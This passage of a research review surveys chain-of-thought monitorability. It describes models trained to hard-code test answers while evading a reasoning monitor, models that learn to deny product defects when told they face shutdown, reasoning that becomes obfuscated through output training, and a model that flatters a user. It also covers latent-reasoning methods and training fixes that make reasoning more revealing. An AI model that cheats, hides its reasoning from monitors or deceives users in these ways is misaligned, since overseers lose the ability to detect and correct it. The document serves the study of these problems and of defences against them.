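Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the visible tests and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They ran the training three times and kept the model that cheated most. On new problems, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed the full set, and 11.2% were correct. The monitor flagged 1.4% of these cheating programs and 2.9% of the others, a score of about 0.01 on OpenAI's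 g-mean² scale.

The researchers then swapped reasoning between this model and a version further trained to repair it. When the cheating model wrote programs from the repaired model's reasoning, it got about 48% right, compared with 12% from its own. The text therefore still affected its programs, so it had not moved its programming entirely inside the network. When the repaired model continued from the cheating model's reasoning, it got only 11% right, so that reasoning seems to have led both models to bad programs even though the monitor detected little wrong with it. This second result is weaker evidence, because the repair training had kept the way the model turns reasoning into programs close to the original.

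McCarthy's *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* also gives direct evidence that text can become harder to read while the reasoning stays the same. Models that lost reward for using particular strings substituted others and kept solving the task by the same method.

### Rewards applied only to the final output

Developers can reward only the final output, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways that training pressure on the output can also affect the reasoning. It draws on work by Marks and others, who call this effect feedback spillover.

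In conditional spillover, penalizing a model's replies also changes its chain of thought, because what the model writes in its reasoning affects what it says in its reply. Suppose a reply mentions cheating 80% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that each reply that mentions cheating loses one point. Attempts that mention cheating in the chain of thought then lose 0.8 points on average, and the others lose 0.1. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely as a whole, including their reasoning, so the model learns to leave cheating out of its chain of thought, although only the reply was graded.

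Parametric spillover happens because the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its reply. Training that makes a phrase such as "I hard-coded the test answers" less likely in the reply can also make it rarer in the reasoning. This could happen even if the developer trained the model only on the tokens of the reply.

The effect of a penalty depends on what it targets. If hidden tests catch the cheating itself, a model can earn more reward by cheating less, and it then has less cheating to mention in its reasoning. A penalty for *admitting* to cheating leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. In the *Concrete Roadmap*'s example, such a penalty suppresses discussion of cheating in the reasoning while the model continues to cheat. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this kind of indirect pressure could also lead a model to encode its reasoning.

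Spillover may reach beyond the tasks a model trained on. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and others in which training on outputs alone made the reasoning less revealing, on new tasks too.

A model can learn from documents to hide its reasoning, without any reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and others that trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented texts about a customer-support model. The first texts taught it to conceal product defects. Later texts described a monitor that reads the chain of thought and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detects plans to conceal defects. None of the texts contained an example of disguised reasoning.

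Before this training, the model disclosed the defect in 98.8% of the cases that had one. Afterwards, it disclosed the defect in 17.3% of cases, explicitly denied it in 55.6%, and refused to answer in most of the rest. The monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials. These figures reflect both sets of texts together, so they don't show how much of the monitor's difficulty came from the texts about monitoring. They do show that a developer could make the reasoning less useful to a monitor without grading it.

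### Replacing written steps with vectors

The methods so far affect the text as a side effect. Latent reasoning methods deliberately replace it with vectors, which also adds computing depth. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, compare several of them. COCONUT, the earliest, deletes the written steps gradually, as stepwise internalization does, but puts a vector in place of each one. Take a shop that buys four boxes of six pens and sends five pens back:

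1. The researchers train the model on the question, the written steps "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 5 = 19", and the answer, 19.
2. They delete the first step. In its place, the model takes the vector from its last layer at the end of the question and feeds it back in as the next input. Training raises the probability of the right answer, given the question, this vector and the remaining written step.
3. They delete the second step as well, so the model produces two vectors in a row and then answers.

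After *i* replacements, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log *P*(answer | question, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, remaining written steps)

where each *z* is a vector. Nothing in this formula requires the first vector to represent 24. Any vector that helps the model to reach 19 will do.

CODI, a later method, skips the gradual replacement. One version of the model, the teacher, writes out the steps, while another, the student, uses only vectors. CODI trains the student to give the right answer and to bring its activations just before the answer closer to the teacher's. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second language model that has to write out each step from the matching vector alone.

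These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 61.9% | 27 tokens on average |
| COCONUT | 45.3% | 6 vectors |
| CODI | 53.0% | 6 vectors |
| SIM-CoT | 54.0% | 6 vectors |

SIM-CoT did slightly better than CODI, so requiring readable steps didn't reduce accuracy here. A developer could use such a decoder to translate the vectors into text for overseers. But as with a probe, a successful translation wouldn't show what the model uses the vectors for.

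Yerram and colleagues also propose C-MTP, a method whose vectors stay closer to words. At each stage, the model picks a few tokens, averages their vectors and feeds the average back in. A developer could record these tokens for a monitor, although the model itself would not receive their order.

Latent reasoning saves a lot of time. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measured the time to answer one question on one graphics processor. CODI kept 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, and PCCoT kept 91% at 3.9 times the speed. The paper's own method, FLaRe, which produces latent thoughts by refining noise in a couple of steps, kept 97% at 3.9 times the speed. In the table above, CODI kept 86% (53.0 ÷ 61.9), so the result depends a good deal on the set-up.

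Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, add fixed blocks of special tokens after the question instead of having the model produce vectors one after another. First, they train the model to predict the next written step after each block without seeing the earlier written steps, so it has to do the intermediate work in the activations at the blocks. Then they drop the written steps and train it to give the final answer after every block, with more weight on the later blocks.

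Because the blocks never change, the model can process them all in a single forward pass. They are like a trained version of Pfau and colleagues' dots, giving the model room for parallel computation but no extra depth. The method still matches or beats earlier latent methods on school mathematics, which suggests that many of those problems don't need much depth. After the first stage of training, a developer could still read a step from each block, but the second stage removes the training that kept the blocks readable.

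Most of these results come from small models. FLaRe's comparisons use models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Aichberger and Hochreiter used GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 models. *OneLatent* (2026) goes up to 9 billion parameters, and at that size latent reasoning scored 8% higher than the best alternative. But its task is recommending products, where written reasoning doesn't reliably help, so removing it does little harm.

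Longer reasoning is a harder test for these methods than a larger model. In the GSM8K experiments, models learn to replace bare formulas, which are much shorter than ordinary chains of thought. Yerram and colleagues therefore also trained models on realistic reasoning about harder mathematics problems, with about 350 tokens per problem. Both CODI and C-MTP fell to roughly 35% of the accuracy of written reasoning. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports progress on the same kind of problem with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Its method shortened the output by about 87% and scored about two points higher than CODI. SIM-CoT and COCONUT couldn't be used on these problems because the solutions aren't divided into clear steps to match with individual vectors.

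Most of the reasoning on short formulas seems to move inside the network, since accuracy largely holds up without the text. On longer, realistic reasoning, accuracy drops by about 65%, which means that much of the reasoning no longer happens. Leading models often write thousands of tokens on hard problems, so the results on longer reasoning better indicate what these methods could currently do for them.

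## Ways to make the text carry more of the reasoning

On some tasks, a model has to rely on its written steps, however the developer trains it. He et al. prove this for what they call maximally serial tasks. Replacing the model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, lowers accuracy to the best any model could achieve by answering immediately.

Few everyday tasks are this strict. The proof also doesn't guarantee that people can read the text, or that the text includes what led the model to its answer. Researchers have therefore tried changing the network, the reward, and what the model can access when it answers.

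### Charging for deep computation

An ordinary transformer runs every token through all its layers, even when the next token is obvious. After writing "walkie-", a model needs little computation to continue, and it can use the spare layers to prepare for later tokens. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, give the model a way to stop early and reward it for doing so:

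1. They add a small component, called an exit head, at every fifth layer. It gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, its vector passes through the remaining layers unchanged, so later tokens that look back at this position find no extra work stored in those layers.
2. They train the exit heads by comparing each layer's prediction with the full network's. Where an earlier layer already predicts much the same next token, the model learns to stop more often.
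3. They use reinforcement learning to push the exits earlier.

The reward in the last step is

*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> − λ × (average exit layer) − β × *D*<sub>KL</sub>

*R*<sub>task</sub> rewards correct answers. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the model's choice of words differs from the original model's. A higher λ increases the penalty on depth.

The main test used Qwen3-4B on questions about what characters in a story believe, with λ = 1.5 and β = 0.25. Average layer use fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% at the start of reinforcement learning to between 55% and 60%, higher than the original model's. Rewarding correct answers may alone explain that gain. Each measurement used only 60 questions. The answers were slightly less coherent than the original model's.

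Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a fall of three percentage points means it uses about one fewer layer per token on average. The model mostly learned to skip the end of the network, and stopped earlier only on very predictable tokens. It can still use all 36 layers where that helps, so the longest calculation it can do in one pass has hardly changed.

For a person, the equivalent would be to make remembering more tiring. According to Gilbert's value-based model, people should then write more notes. But someone with an overloaded memory already knows that a note would help, whereas a language model has to learn during training that text can replace layers.

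Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether their model's text became more faithful or easier to monitor. If the method works at a larger scale, it should mainly move calculations into the text. A model can decide within a few layers to follow a hint, and the reward still allows it to use all its layers on difficult tokens, which might include the token where it decides to cheat. The reward also doesn't depend on what the text means, so correct arithmetic with a false explanation of its purpose would score just as well.

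How much the model slows down depends on how much more it writes. If it uses 95% of its layers, its chain of thought could grow by about 5% before it took more computation than the original. A larger λ could make the model write out much more of its reasoning, but would probably also reduce accuracy.

### Answering from the notes alone

Two methods from before 2025 put the model in a position similar to that of someone who has only a colleague's personal notes. The colleague could leave things out because they remember the rest, but the reader can't fill the gaps.

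The older one is question decomposition. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested it on a model built from the same base as Claude 1.3. Their strictest version works like this:

1. The model breaks a question into simpler ones. Asked whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, it might ask how many members each had.
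2. It answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.
3. It puts those answers into any subquestions that depend on them, and continues until it has what it needs.
4. It answers the original question using the list of subquestions and answers.

In a looser version, the model writes the subquestions and answers in a single context, like an ordinary chain of thought. The researchers compared the methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets:

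| | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering each subquestion in a separate context gave the best results on both tests of faithfulness, but kept only a third of the accuracy gain from a chain of thought (2.1 of 6.3 points). It also takes many calls to the model. Answering them all in a single context lost almost no accuracy, and the model relied on the subquestions much more than on an ordinary chain of thought. However, a biased prompt hurt this version the most, so the protection against bias seems to come from separating the contexts.

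Answering subquestions separately prevents some of the bias but doesn't reveal it. If the prompt includes a user's wrong suggestion, the model can't use that suggestion when answering a subquestion such as how many members a band has. But it sees the original question when it writes the subquestions and when it gives the final answer, so it may still choose slanted subquestions or ignore an answer that conflicts with the suggestion. An overseer gets more reliable intermediate answers but doesn't learn how the model would have answered the subquestions if it had seen the suggestion.

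Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, a paper they have since revised, remove the question from the last step too. The model reads the question and writes a limited amount of reasoning, from 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. The system then deletes the question, and the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. The reward is

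*R* = ln *P*(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln *P*′(correct answer | old reasoning)

where *P*′ and the old reasoning come from the model before training. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the original gave it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty also keeps the model's writing close to its original style.

The answer step can't draw on the activations behind the original words either, because the network processes the reasoning afresh without the question. Viteri and colleagues compared it with a version trained in the same way that could still see the question:

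| Task | Before training | Answer step sees question and reasoning | Answer step sees only reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The average loss was 3.6 points, but on MMLU it was 13, possibly because the reasoning there has to include the relevant parts of the question and its options within 150 tokens. A higher limit might help, but answers would be slower.

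Before training, the model answered addition problems by listing the numbers and giving a wrong total. Afterwards, it wrote running sums, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133.

When the researchers damaged the reasoning, the model that saw only the text lost 8.9 points more accuracy on average than the other. We would expect this, since it had no other information to use. The tests with Mistral, Phi and GPT-2 are more informative. The text also became more useful to these models as training went on, and GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated private code, so the reasoning was probably in ordinary language.

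Viteri and colleagues say that their design makes the text sufficient to produce the answer but doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the model's internal reasoning. The model could work out the answer while it reads the question and then write an argument for it. For example, if the prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, the model can write a plausible case for B, and the answer step, which never sees the professor's opinion, will choose B. The text produces the answer, but an overseer who reads it doesn't learn why the model argued for B.

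### Rewarding text that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues add a separate training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. They need neither a monitor nor examples of misbehaviour, because the reward comes from the model's own probabilities:

1. The model makes *n* attempts at the same prompt *x*. Attempt *i* has a chain of thought *z*<sub>*i*</sub> and an output *o*<sub>*i*</sub>.
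2. The researchers calculate how probable each output is after its own chain of thought, and after each of the others.
3. They reward a chain of thought if its own output is more probable after it than after the average chain.

The formula is

*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1 ÷ length of *o*<sub>*i*</sub>) × [ln *P*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>) − ln (average over *k* of *P*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>))]

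and its average estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, per token of output.

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task. In one chain of thought, it says it will hard-code the expected results of the two visible tests. In the other, it plans a general solution. The cheating program has a probability of 0.8 after the first chain and 0.2 after the second, an average of 0.5. Before division by length, the first chain's reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47. If both chains were vague and the program had the same probability after each, the reward would be 0. The model therefore gains by making clear which program it is about to write.

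A model could also meet this objective with a private code, for instance by starting every cheating attempt with "Let me see" and every honest one with "Let me think". To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model when a given chain of thought starts leading to different outputs than before, so giving an old phrase a new meaning lowers the reward. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest.

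They tried to repair the three damaged models described earlier, which had lost monitorability through compression, through training against a monitor, and through documents about monitoring. These are the results for the last two:

| | Damaged model | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to evade a monitor** | | |
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
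| Other programs that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| **Trained on documents about monitoring** | | |
| Defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor flags | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The number of programs that cheated without being flagged fell from about 85 to 17 in every 100. Undetected denials fell from about 34 to 2 in every 100 cases with a defect. Much of this improvement came from better behaviour. Anwar and colleagues call it revelation when a model behaves as before but its text now shows what it is doing, and replacement when both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The programming results were mostly replacement. There were fewer cheats, but the monitor still missed over 60% of them.

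Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats but also flagged 20.1% of the other programs. Only 20.7% of programs were correct. In the experiment with product defects, dropping the penalty ended the denials. How strict the penalty should be therefore seems to depend on the task.

For the compressed model, the looser of two repair settings recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, while keeping 73% to 82% of the token savings. Accuracy on AIME rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still far below the 77.9% before compression. The size of the monitorability recovery is uncertain. Another comparison in the paper gives the repaired model 3.47 on GPQA-Diamond, no better than its 3.48 before repair, so the two sets of scores don't seem to be on the same scale.

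The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, the researchers gave monitors the first part of a model's reasoning and asked them to predict whether the reply would be safe. The monitors' balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. A probe trained on the model's activations improved by similar amounts and still outperformed the text monitors.

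The main drawback was longer reasoning. With the looser setting, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 to 115 sentences, while its accuracy stayed about the same (50.4% before and 49.6% after). The share of its chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose only from 42% to 45%, which is within the margin of error. Users would wait longer, and much of the extra text might make no difference to the answer.

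A second paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tests the same idea as part of ordinary reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning could become misleading even when they rewarded only task performance. In one task, the grader mistakenly accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write plausible mathematics with correct intermediate steps and then give a negative number as its answer. Adding the information reward prevented this, even when the reward also included a monitor's verdict.

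But informative text isn't always easier to monitor. When the model had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, the reward made its text more complete and reduced cheating without stopping it. During that training, the information measure and the monitor's accuracy tended to move in opposite directions (rank correlation −0.42).

To test whether a model would game the information reward itself, the researchers explained the reward to GPT-OSS-120B. When they described the formula in full and how to exploit it, the share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26%. When they told the model only that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share was 55%. Copying the answer gains little if the other attempts reach the same answer, because their text predicts it too. The researchers conclude that gaming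 made no meaningful difference, although the information estimate was 26% higher with the simpler prompt. A more capable model might find a better exploit.

A model can also mislead a reader without gaming the formula. If it answers B because the professor said B, it can instead write "the chemistry points to B", which predicts the answer just as well. The reward encourages text that reveals what the model is about to do, including plans that a purely correct calculation might omit, but it favours the true reason only if that reason predicts the output better than a false one.

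### Rewarding text that reveals an influence

To bring out reasons, developers can test whether the text helps a reader predict what the model would have done in a different situation. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this into a training method:

1. They take a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and make a copy without the cue.
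2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the other version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say how the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten tries to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

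Naming a cue as a cause in every explanation doesn't work, because when the cue made no difference, the simulator will wrongly predict that the answer changes without it.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B argued that this was a minor matter and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but that it would "align with your perspective". The trained model still flattered the user, but an overseer could now see that it was doing so.

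On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to kinds of cue the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, and the reasoning stayed about the same length (137 words before, 133 after). Without the rewriting step, reinforcement learning took five times as long, generalised less well and lengthened the text to 187 words.

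The method worked much less well on evidence *against* an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. On a combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". The gains were about two points, and they found no transfer between training on these changes and training on cues. This looks more like learning to report familiar kinds of influence than a general ability to report reasons.

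The simulator also checks only a prediction, so an invented explanation would earn the same reward as a true one if it led to the right prediction. In the donut example, the model might have gone along with the user from the start and invented its first moral verdict to make the confession sound complete. And developers can use the test only for influences they can add or remove. They can delete a professor's opinion from a prompt, but they can't remove an aim they don't know the model has.

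Another option is to question the model afterwards. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a monitor detects misbehaviour more easily when it also sees the reasoning the model writes in response to follow-up questions. This needs no training and uses extra tokens only when someone asks. But the model writes the new text after the decision, so it may be a reconstruction, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

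### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

Both of these training methods reward the reasoning, which some developers try to avoid. OpenAI warned in 2025 that strong supervision of the reasoning could teach models to hide their intent. Its policy since then has been to reward reasoning models for their answers or actions during training, without grading their chains of thought.

Leaving the reasoning text alone during training adds no tokens and needs no new architecture. However, the developer can't directly penalize bad reasoning that it can see, and has to correct the behaviour in some other way. The practice also preserves only what the model already writes, so it won't add a motive that was never in the text.

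The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated check found that graders had access to the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

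Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident.

Redwood Research also examined OpenAI's evidence, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant. The reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

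The remaining worry is about rare statements. Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of these, and the graders marked it down each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning it, while the average monitorability score stayed the same. Sharing the reasoning might also have changed the graders' verdict in 1% of cases without showing up in OpenAI's checks. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, that would be

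10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

of training in which the content of the reasoning affected the reward. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading mostly applied pressure to more samples than the accidents did, and the properties they tested didn't change substantially. But a model might stop mentioning a rare motive sooner than it changes its general style.

Redwood Research estimates around a 3% chance that the training suppressed this kind of statement. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when the model attempted one. Overseers would mainly lose early evidence of the aim, which most of the other methods also fail to bring out.

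Rewarding a model for its outputs can still put pressure on its reasoning text, even if graders never see that text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows this happening in two ways and introduces a remedy for each. First, when one network writes both the reasoning and the reply, training the reply can also change the reasoning. Second, the reply's reward can directly reinforce the reasoning tokens that came before it. In principle, a developer could prevent the first by using separate networks, though these would take more memory and complicate training, and the second by applying the reply's reward only to the reply's tokens.

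OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a model whose own reasoning was never graded may still learn to write like one whose reasoning was graded. Redwood Research thinks that this inheritance and spillover could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The rule also doesn't affect pretraining, where OpenAI found that better text prediction improves reasoning without written steps.

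A strict version of the rule would forbid the information reward and the simulator test along with the harmful kinds of grading. The argument for an exception is that neither rewards a model for looking innocent. A chain of thought that admits to cheating can get the maximum score from both, whereas a monitor would penalize it. The risk is that a model trained to write for a reader also gets better at controlling what the reader sees. Anwar and colleagues tested the compressed model for this. After correcting for length, they found that it followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 6.1% of the time before the repair and 7.0% after, which they don't consider a meaningful increase. This is some reassurance about one model, but GPT-6 Astra already scores about 60% on OpenAI's measure of such control, and Anwar and colleagues haven't shown that their gains would hold in a model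 with that much control over its text.
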